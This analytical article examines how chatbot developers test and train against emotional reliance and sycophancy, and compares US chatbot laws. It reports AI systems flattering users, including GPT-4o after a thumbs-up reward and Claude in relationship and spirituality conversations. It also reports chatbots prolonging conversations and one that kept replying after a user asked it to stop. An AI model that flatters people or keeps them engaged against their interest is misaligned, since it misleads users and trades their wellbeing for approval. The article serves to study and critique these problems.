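Microsoft has published less detail on this subject. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) refers briefly to policies for managing risks in sensitive interactions between people and AI. KVIA, a television station in Texas, reports that Microsoft trains Copilot to encourage users to interact with other people and has added shared chats for up to 32 people. Shared chats let people talk to one another while planning something like a holiday, but someone who is confiding in Copilot is unlikely to invite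 others.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin notes. The company needs a test to find out how far the models fall short on emotional reliance.

### OpenAI's test for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. If the average user sent 26 messages a week, as in July 2025, these people each sent an average of only about five messages a week that showed such signs (26 × 0.03 ÷ 0.15).

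This group is much smaller than the one in five American chatbot users who told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. OpenAI was looking for possible signs of attachment that comes at the expense of other relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and most people who ask a chatbot for comfort show no such signs. The estimate is rough, as estimates of rare behaviour usually are, and OpenAI says it may change substantially as its methods improve.

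Cases this rare are hard to study in ordinary traffic, so OpenAI also built a test from more than 1,000 difficult conversations. It deliberately chose ones that were likely to draw a bad response. A language model then grades each new response against OpenAI's policies. The company reported three comparisons for emotional reliance:

| Measure | Older model | Result for the GPT-5 update of 3 October 2025 |
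|---|---|---|
| Automated test | GPT-5, August 2025 | Passed 97.6%, up from 50.7% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 responses | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired responses |
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 80% fewer responses that fell short |

The score in the first row is weaker evidence of a near-complete solution than it seems. The company's announcement describes the score as compliance with "desired behavior", but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines a pass as producing no content that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence disallow. A bland reply that ignored the person's attachment might well pass.

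OpenAI also chose the conversations in a way that favours the new model. It built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a later model with different weaknesses would do better on the test even if it did worse on other cases. OpenAI says that error rates on the test don't represent ordinary use, so the results don't show that the August model encouraged unhealthy attachment half the time in ordinary use.

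OpenAI both wrote the policies and trained the model to follow them, so the clinicians' ratings are a useful check. They show a clear but smaller improvement, though compared with a different model. Clinicians agreed with one another about responses to sensitive conversations only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97.6% can't mean that experts would approve of nearly every reply.

OpenAI gives an example of how it wants its model to respond when a user says they would rather talk to AIs like ChatGPT than to real people. The model replies that it is glad they enjoy talking, but that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it. It says that people can surprise and challenge them in ways a screen can't, and asks what makes the conversations with it feel easier. It also says that it can be there whenever they want to talk, so the reply encourages human company while reminding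 the user of the chatbot's main advantage over it.

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, alongside suicide and self-harm. This may matter more than any single score, because a developer that tests for reliance before each release can notice when a new model is worse in this respect, even if the change was accidental. Anthropic has also begun to report in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, how well Claude follows its principles on honesty and user autonomy.

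### A taxonomy and a detector

While OpenAI's test examines the model's replies, Nguyen and colleagues looked at the user's side of the conversation. They classified emotional overreliance into 14 behaviours that someone reading a transcript can recognise, based on 44 earlier publications selected from about 600 candidates. From another 69 papers, they drew up a separate list of 35 relational harms, such as loss of self-trust, conflict with a partner or a shrinking social circle.

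They applied both lists to their 114 companion-app conversations, which came from 110 adults and excluded pure role-play. Three to five people read each conversation and labelled every turn, and a label stayed only if a majority agreed. Before the labellers discussed their disagreements, their median agreement on the overreliance behaviours was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

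Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open-weight language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could recognise the same behaviours. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged turns that really show the behaviour) with recall (the share of real cases that the detector finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Behaviour | Conversations with it | Best F1 |
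|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a real companion with experiences of its own | 58 | 0.70 |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 0.85 |
| Trusting the AI's personal advice | 22 | 0.91 |
| Seeking comfort from the AI itself | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting the AI judge emotional matters | 13 | 0.93 |
| Catching emotions from the AI | 9 | 0.91 |
| Distress when the AI breaks its role | 8 | 0.77 |
| Distress after a conflict with the AI | 6 | 0.78 |
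| Claiming that only the AI can meet a need | 5 | 0.96 |
| Having no need to talk to others | 5 | 0.00 |
| Feeling less alone | 4 | 1.00 |
| Making the AI part of one's identity | 3 | 0.91 |
| Fear that the AI doesn't care | 2 | 0.96 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 0.00 |

The detectors met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. They fell short on having no need for other people and returning compulsively, which are probably the clearest signs of overreliance on the list. These two behaviours were also the rarest, with six examples between them. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to a chatbot, and a compulsive return looks like any other return unless the user comments on it.

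Several of the high scores are less impressive than they look. For each behaviour, the table gives the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, all tested on the same conversations. The perfect score for feeling less alone is based on seven turns by a handful of people. The detectors could also read up to five turns after the one they were judging, which a safeguard in a live conversation couldn't do.

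The biggest practical problem is that the behaviours are rare. Nguyen and colleagues tested the detectors on samples in which one turn in five showed the behaviour, so that they could compare rare behaviours with common ones. In those samples, a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of other turns would be right in about 92% of its flags, for an F1 of 0.91. But users claimed that the AI alone could meet a need in only 16 of the full set of 12,726 user turns. The same detector would find about 14 of those and wrongly flag about 254 others, so only about one flag in 19 would be right. The researchers warn that their scores don't show how precise the detectors would be at natural rates.

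Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, compared with 63.2% for at least one overreliance behaviour, and no single behaviour reliably accompanied harm. Some of the overlap between overreliance and harm exists by definition, because the harms include "dependency" and "attachment", which make up about a fifth of all the harm the readers recorded.

Developers of general assistants couldn't use the list of behaviours unchanged, because the behaviour labelled in the most turns is sharing one's private life, which anyone asking ChatGPT about a divorce has to do. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence, and recommend that safeguards respond to patterns that recur and reinforce one another.

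### Why each reply can pass while the series fails

A test that grades single replies can't detect emotional reliance that shows in how often someone comes back and what they stop doing elsewhere. Suppose the woman with the difficult colleague writes to ChatGPT every evening for a month. Each time, it replies sympathetically, helps her think about the next day and mentions that her sister might be good to talk to. A grader who read any one of these replies would pass it, and so would most clinicians. But over the month she may have stopped calling her sister, and the replies may have made that easier.

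Reading all thirty conversations together would help a grader somewhat, but it may not show whether a user has other support. Only 22% of the people in Anthropic's guidance study mentioned having sought support elsewhere. The others may have had plenty and seen no reason to bring it up, so it would be hard to tell whether a woman who never mentions her sister is out of touch with her.

The model may not have the whole history either. According to the October 2025 Spec, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system drops part of it and prioritizes the newest and most relevant messages. The user may not know which parts are gone. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance, but said it needed to improve its safeguards in long conversations.

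OpenAI has since worked on the problem, mostly for more urgent dangers than emotional reliance. Its October 2025 update achieved over 95% reliability in a set of hard, long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI has also tested "safety summaries" as part of its work on risks that become clear only over time, when signs are spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the summaries. This work has so far covered only self-harm and harm to others.

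That order of priorities makes sense because a missed suicide plan can be fatal within hours, whereas a slow retreat from friends leaves more time to notice. Emotional reliance is also harder to define across many conversations, since frequent use isn't a problem in itself. A test could use simulated users who return over several weeks with the same worry and gradually say less about other people. Graders would judge whether the model detected this pattern.

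### Training Claude to agree less

Anthropic's 2026 guidance study is the clearest public example of a developer measuring a fault, in this case sycophancy, training against it and testing again. Sycophancy differs from encouraging reliance, but the two are related. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot became more inclined to ask AI for advice than people who talked to a neutral one.

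An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise proportionate, and spoke frankly. Claude might fail by agreeing, after hearing only one side, that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them, or by helping a person read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

The grader found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It made up 12% of guidance conversations, so at a rate of 25% it would account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

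Anthropic found that people pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic thinks it is harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic and hears only one side.

But extra pushback can explain very little of the gap between relationships and other subjects. If the 18% and 9% rates applied to every subject, the overall sycophancy rate would be 10.4% with pushback in 15% of conversations and 10.9% with pushback in 21%. The actual rate for relationships was 25%, so Claude must have been more sycophantic about them for other reasons too. The one-sided accounts are an obvious candidate. Conversations with pushback are probably also longer, which gives Claude more chances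 to be sycophantic.

To build the training data, Anthropic collected the ways people pushed Claude into agreeing, such as criticising its first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail. It used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. Claude produced two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. This method lets Anthropic train on thousands of difficult situations without waiting for real people to get into them. But if the grading copy consistently misjudges some kinds of response, the new model can learn the same error.

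Anthropic then ran what it calls a stress test, using real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave a new model the first part of each conversation as if the new model had written the earlier replies itself, a technique known as prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so a model given several flattering replies as its own has to change course to be frank.

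In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, which had the same kind of training data, also improved. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

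The result doesn't show that the artificial conversations caused the improvement. Many things change between one model and the next, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new data for comparison. Sycophancy also fell on subjects the new data didn't cover. Anthropic describes this as the improvement generalising, which may be right, but some other change could also have made the model less sycophantic about everything. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the new data and one without, would separate these explanations. That would be expensive for a full-sized model, but a developer could try it on a small one.

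The test measures how well a model recovers after earlier replies have gone wrong, in conversations that Anthropic chose because they went wrong. It doesn't show that the ordinary rate of flattery in conversations about relationships fell from 25% to 12.5%, because a model might get better at recovering without getting better at avoiding the first flattering reply. To measure the ordinary rate, Anthropic would have to grade a new random sample of conversations with the new model.

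### What happens when users grade the replies

Even a good test may not help if another part of training works against it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the part of training that limited sycophancy. People gave a thumbs up to replies that agreed with them, so the model learned to agree. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, the New York Times went further and reported that OpenAI had optimised GPT-4o for maximum engagement.

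Anthropic found a similar pattern in ratings of Claude. *Who's in Charge?* analyzes about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that could leave people less able to form accurate beliefs, judge by their own values, or act on those values. The Decoder reports that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and one in 6,000 to distort actions. Milder forms were more common, at one in 50 to one in 70.

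These rates measure the potential for disempowerment, not observed harm. The researchers also recorded factors that made disempowerment more likely, including emotional attachment to Claude, which appeared in one conversation in 1,200, and reliance or dependency, which appeared in one in 2,500. In the dependent conversations, people consulted Claude compulsively over 40 to more than 300 exchanges, and one asked whether to shower or eat first. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in users, in what they felt comfortable discussing, or in who gave feedback.

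In the affected conversations, people asked what to do, or whether they were in the wrong, and Claude told them. It rarely pushed them in any direction. People gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average, but approval fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted value judgment or on a script Claude had written. Some of these users wrote that they should have listened to their own intuition.

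A developer that trains on immediate ratings will mostly miss this regret. Suppose an assistant writes an angry message for each of 100 people, and 80 of them give it a thumbs up. Ten people send theirs, and eight of them come back to complain. Approvals outnumber complaints ten to one, so training would make the assistant more willing to write angry messages. In practice the imbalance would probably be worse, since many people who regret a message never go back to rate the conversation.

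Leaving out users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't remove the problem. Developers also use preference models, which learn to predict which of two replies is better and then score millions of replies during training. Anthropic examined one that it had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes scored a reply with disempowerment potential higher than an alternative without it. The researchers therefore consider reducing sycophancy necessary but not enough, and suggest safeguards that detect patterns lasting beyond a single message.

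Another improvement would be to follow up with users after Claude has given them guidance. Anthropic considers this promising, and it could reveal regret that the first rating missed. It would work less well for false beliefs, because people who had apparently adopted one and acted on it still rated their conversations favourably.

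## What an assistant should do by default when use turns personal

Better grading of replies would still leave developers to decide which replies they want. That involves several separate choices:

| Choice | At one end | At the other |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Polite and businesslike | Affectionate, with jokes and expressions of feeling |
| Comfort during a task | Only if the user asks | Whenever the user mentions a feeling |
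| Saying that the conversation has changed | Never | A notice each time emotional support begins |
| Suggesting a friend or professional | Only if someone may be in danger | In every emotional conversation |
| Memory of emotional conversations | None | Everything, used freely |
| Breaks | No prompts | A prompt after a fixed time |
| Ending | The assistant stops when the user does | Every reply closes with a question or an offer |

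A developer can combine these in any way. An assistant can be warm and still let people leave, or cold and keep asking questions.

### One email, three replies

Suppose the woman whose colleague took credit for her work asks ChatGPT to make her email firmer, and adds that she cried in the toilets after the meeting. She hasn't asked for comfort. ChatGPT could respond in one of three ways:

| Reply | What she reads |
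|---|---|
| Task only | The new draft |
| Warm, then back to the task | "I'm sorry, that sounds like a horrible meeting. Here's a firmer version." |
| Inviting | "I'm so sorry. Do you want to tell me what happened before we work on the email?" |

The task-only reply gives her what she asked for, and she may have mentioned crying only to explain why the email had to be firm. But she could also take the silence as indifference. The warm reply takes her a few seconds longer to read. The inviting reply could improve the email, because what happened in the meeting affects whether she should ask for credit, an apology or a talk with their manager. She might also reveal something worse, such as months of bullying. But answering it would delay the email and make her relive the meeting when she may have another one in ten minutes.

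For a single exchange, the warm reply seems the best default. It acknowledges what she wrote and lets her decide whether to say more. If she had hinted at hurting herself, the developer's crisis rules would apply instead.

Suppose she comes back on twenty evenings with another message to the colleague, and gets the same kind of reply each time. Task-only replies give her twenty competent emails. They don't encourage her to confide in ChatGPT, but they also don't point out that the dispute is getting no better. She may take her feelings to her sister, to another app or to nobody. The warm replies add a sympathetic sentence each time, which may start to sound automatic. If each inviting reply leads her to write five extra messages, she will have sent ChatGPT 100 extra messages about the colleague, all from her side of the dispute.

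The first invitation is probably the most useful, because it can bring out facts that change the advice. By the twentieth evening there is little left to learn, and she has had nineteen evenings to get used to confiding in ChatGPT. The nearest evidence is a trial by Kirk and colleagues, also about twenty sessions long, in which emotional topics increased reliance more than a warm manner did. This suggests that an invitation carries more risk than a sympathetic sentence, because it changes the subject and not just the tone. However, the trial's participants had to discuss their assigned topic, whereas she could decline the invitation.

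None of the three replies is a good default for all twenty evenings, so a developer could start with the warm one and have the model change its approach when the same dispute keeps coming back. As part of helping with the email on the fifth evening, it might mention that this is her fifth message to him and ask what happened after the others, or whether her manager knows.

### Warmth by device

Microsoft's researchers found that people use Copilot in more personal ways on phones than on desktop computers. In their view, a mobile agent "might prioritize empathy, brevity, and personal guidance", while a desktop agent should focus on information and getting work done (reported in Axios, *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal*).

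This would spare many office workers sympathy they don't want. But the researchers based the suggestion on how people use Copilot, not on a test of whether warmer replies on phones helped anyone. The device is also a poor guide to any one conversation, since the woman might write her email on the train and confide in Copilot at her desk after hours. And if personal conversations are concentrated on phones, extra warmth there would reach the people most likely to become attached. Keeping replies brief, as the researchers also suggest, would limit this risk somewhat, because a short, kind reply is less likely to draw someone into a long conversation.

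Sarah Bird, who leads responsible AI products at Microsoft, told Axios that what suits one person may not suit another. That is a reason to let people choose how warmly the assistant responds, whichever device they use.

### Telling people that the conversation has changed

Shi and colleagues want regulators to require two notices. When people sign up, the company would tell them that their conversations may come to involve emotional support, that this may weaken their preference for human connection, and that AI is no substitute for it. Later, a brief notice would appear whenever a conversation moved from a task to emotional support. They reason that most people don't notice this change as it happens.

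The interviews by Vecchione and colleagues support that reasoning, but they also give reason to doubt that notices would change much. Participants knew they were talking to a machine and recognised risks such as dependency and flattery. They kept using it because other support was unavailable, unaffordable or awkward to ask for. Vecchione and colleagues argue that disclosure rules wrongly assume people lack information, when the problem is that they have few other options.

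Notices may still help some people. Someone in her first week of using ChatGPT who has a sister to call could act on a notice more easily than someone who has confided in it for a year and can't afford therapy. The interviews covered only established users, so they can't show how newcomers would respond.

A notice could also backfire. In the email case, it would appear just after the woman said she had been crying, and she might think she had done something wrong. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of relationships with companion apps and assistants, found that about a third of users reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. A notice that treats confiding as a warning sign could add to that shame and make people less willing to tell a friend about the relationship. Shi and colleagues did not test their proposals, so both the benefit and the harm are guesses.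 A company could test this by showing the notice to a random half of users and asking everyone a few months later whom they last turned to with a problem.

### When to suggest other people

Shi and colleagues also want assistants to occasionally prompt users to share the same worry with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for how chatbots handle companionship, similarly treats a chatbot as maintaining boundaries when it suggests that the user talk to a human instead, and as reinforcing companionship when it presents itself as better than human company or keeps the user talking longer than the question needs.

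But a referral is little use to someone who can't get professional help. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025, and a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were not taking new patients. Anthropic found people telling Claude they had come because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Telling them to see a therapist repeats advice they have already been unable to follow. The suggestion does less harm if the assistant makes it while still helping them.

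Developers usually can't tell which users have someone else to turn to. Of the people who sought guidance from Claude, 22% mentioned other support, but some of them may have consulted only a website, because Anthropic counted digital sources. The other 78% didn't mention any, so developers can't tell whether they are isolated or have enough support. A default will patronise many of these users if it assumes they are isolated and fail others if it assumes they have friends.

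The assistant could ask, "Have you talked to anyone else about this?" The question might remind the woman to call her sister. If she said she had nobody, the assistant could help her look for low-cost counselling or plan how to raise the problem with a coworker she trusts. Asking every evening would be nagging, though, and some people would say yes just to stop the questions.

Defenders of adult choice may object even to that question. An adult can reasonably prefer a chatbot to a tired friend, just as she might prefer a diary, and a company that steers her elsewhere is imposing its own idea of a good social life. *Digital Companionship* also reports that some users made changes they had struggled to make alone, and that the confidence they gained often carried over to their interactions with people. These are users' own accounts, without a comparison group, but they are a reason not to treat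 every relationship with a chatbot as a problem.

A developer has to choose a default before the user has said what she wants, so this argument doesn't settle what the default should be. It better supports making settings that are easy to change and that keep working. Several of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had written standing instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them, and some still had to keep correcting it. Vecchione and colleagues see this as a design failure, because people have to do this work when they are upset and least able to. They want developers to build in the limits and the willingness to challenge users. They also attribute much of the reliance to gaps in care, and no default can fix those gaps or shorten a 48-day wait.

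### Memory, breaks and endings

Shi and colleagues want regulation to cap what assistants carry over between emotionally supportive conversations. They argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment, but the evidence for this is weak. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied memory and found mostly no effect over four weeks. A cap would also make ChatGPT less helpful on the woman's fifth evening, because it would respond as if the dispute were new and couldn't mention that the first four emails had changed nothing.

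*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion apps, proposes letting users control what a chatbot remembers because their preferences differ. It also advises developers not to use memory to create a feeling of exclusivity. For adults, user control seems a better starting point than a fixed cap on memory, although many people never open a settings page. A compromise would be for the assistant to record by default that a subject keeps coming up, but drop the details unless the user chose to save them.

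Privacy is a separate reason for restraint. Chatbot conversations lack the legal protections of clinical care, and a court can order a company to hand them over. Vecchione and colleagues want companies to get consent that users can withdraw before using sensitive emotional data for advertising, targeting or model training.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the best-known rule on breaks, requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors, by default, to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. Only the longest sessions that Vecchione and colleagues' participants recorded in their diaries would trigger such a reminder. Someone who wrote about the same worry for twenty minutes on each of twenty evenings would spend six hours and forty minutes on it without seeing a reminder.

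Vecchione and colleagues suggest that assistants should also scale back when a conversation becomes repetitive. One participant said a chatbot's continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and a later conversation with a therapist resolved the problem. But a badly timed prompt to take a break could cut off someone in distress, and people may learn to dismiss these prompts without reading them. None of the month-long trials varied break prompts, so they can't show whether the prompts help.

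The default for ending conversations is easier to choose. Offering to shorten the draft can save the woman some typing, but asking another question after she has said goodnight mainly prolongs the conversation. One participant told a chatbot to stop and ask no more questions, and it still replied, saying it wouldn't bother them. Unless someone may be in danger, there is little reason for an assistant to keep a conversation going by default after the user has ended it.

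The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) makes part of this law for minors. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from acting lonely or hurt when a minor wants to leave, and from prompting minors to return for emotional support. OpenAI's example of a good reply to someone who prefers AI to people includes an offer to be there whenever they want to talk. That offer might come close to violating the law if made to a minor in Washington, although it is milder than a reminder to come back.

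### Who gains from a longer conversation

The 100 extra messages in the email case would give a company that sells adverts more chances to show them. Axios reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was testing adverts in ChatGPT and that growing personal use could help its advertising business. Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of adverts.

A company that charges a flat subscription and runs no adverts has less reason to prolong each conversation, but it still gains when users grow attached to its assistant. If the woman pays $20 a month, her extra messages use computing power and bring in no more money, but she is less likely to cancel if the assistant has become important to her. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Axios that the big AI companies originally avoided promoting their chatbots as companions, probably because they knew how difficult the issues were. Axios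 adds that people who become loyal to a chatbot for work want to use it for everything else too.

Shi and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to separate emotional support from engagement metrics, such as time spent, message volume and return visits. A company would first have to identify the emotional conversations, and its classifier could miss a sympathetic exchange inside an email request, which would then still count toward the metrics. Removing those metrics from training altogether would avoid this problem, but it would require much more of companies.

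Vecchione and colleagues want to hold companies responsible for the design of their assistants. They accept that some features, such as flattery, may emerge from training unintentionally, but argue that companies can foresee the effects. Their interviews show that users suspect companies of trying to keep them talking, but the interviews don't show what companies trained their models to do. That evidence would have to come from inside the companies, and Vecchione and colleagues call for formal records of every model change and outside access to data on how people use the models.

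Companies also have a financial reason for caution. The law firm ZwillGen notes several lawsuits alleging that chatbots fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety.

### Whether the law reaches general assistants

Shi and colleagues want the law to cover general assistants unambiguously. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, arguably covers them already. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. How a company markets the product doesn't matter. The law exempts bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. People also use ChatGPT for companionship, so it doesn't seem to fit the exemption.

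Companies can still argue, for example, that an assistant with no memory between sessions can't sustain a relationship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects uncertainty about general-purpose products to continue. *The Rest of the West*, also from the Forum, says that general-purpose chatbots could fall under both California's and Washington's laws even if companionship isn't their main function. It also suggests that California's reference to social needs may widen the definition, but that reference adds a condition, which would normally narrow it.

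Even if these laws cover ChatGPT, they leave most of the choices about adults to the developer:

| | California, SB 243 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Telling adults that it is AI | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | At the start and every three hours |
| Break reminders for adults | None | None |
| Reminders for minors | That it is AI, and to take a break, every three hours | That it is AI, at the start and every hour |
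| Rules against manipulative engagement | None | For minors |
| Plan for handling talk of suicide or self-harm | Required | Required |
| Enforcement includes | Lawsuits by people who suffer injury, for at least $1,000 per violation | The state's consumer protection law |

The required notices also differ from the ones Shi and colleagues want. They tell the woman that ChatGPT is a machine, which she knows, but not that her request for an email has turned into emotional support.

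In one respect, Washington State's law applies more broadly to workplace tools than California's. Its exemption for business tools excludes bots that sustain a relationship and produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions, so a workplace assistant with a memory and a sympathetic manner might count as a companion. However, the law defines a user as someone who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use". Under a literal reading, the woman might not be a user while she drafts a work email, but might become one when she starts talking about how she feels.

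Oregon's similar law, SB 1546, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes the Oregon law's definition as narrower, with more exemptions, and based on how a system behaves rather than what it can do. A general assistant could therefore have a stronger argument that the definition doesn't cover it.

California has since gone further for minors with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law sets time limits for minors, requires built-in mental health resources and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations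 with ChatGPT. In an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California State Assembly said that it kept SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the same arguments about general assistants would apply.

### What the public thinks

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to hurt or help people who use them for support. Yam gives the results:

| View of chatbots | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
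|---|---|---|---|
| They do more to hurt | 39% | 36% | 29% |
| They do more to help | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| They do neither | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Not sure | 27% | 33% | 31% |

Each time, more people said "hurt" than "help," but never a majority. On stress, slightly more people were unsure than said chatbots hurt. The woman's tense email has more to do with stress than loneliness, so the public seems least hostile to the kind of support likely to come up during a work task.

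Adults under 30 are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49% of them said chatbots do more to hurt lonely people, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. More of the older group were unsure (40%). Asian adults were more positive, as 37% said chatbots help lonely people and 25% said they hurt, although Pew's figures for this group cover only English speakers. More broadly, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69% of American adults expect AI to weaken bonds between people at least somewhat.

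People are less pessimistic about their own experience. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reports a survey of 496 Americans in which 10% said chatbots had made their loneliness better, 5% said worse, 45% said no different, and 40% had never used one. Among those who had used one, about 17% said better, 8% worse and 75% no different.

Some people may not notice a gradual change in themselves, or Pew's question may have reminded respondents of tragic cases in the news. The two surveys also cover different groups. Pew asked about people who turn to chatbots because they are lonely, while the users Verasight surveyed include people who have only asked for a recipe.
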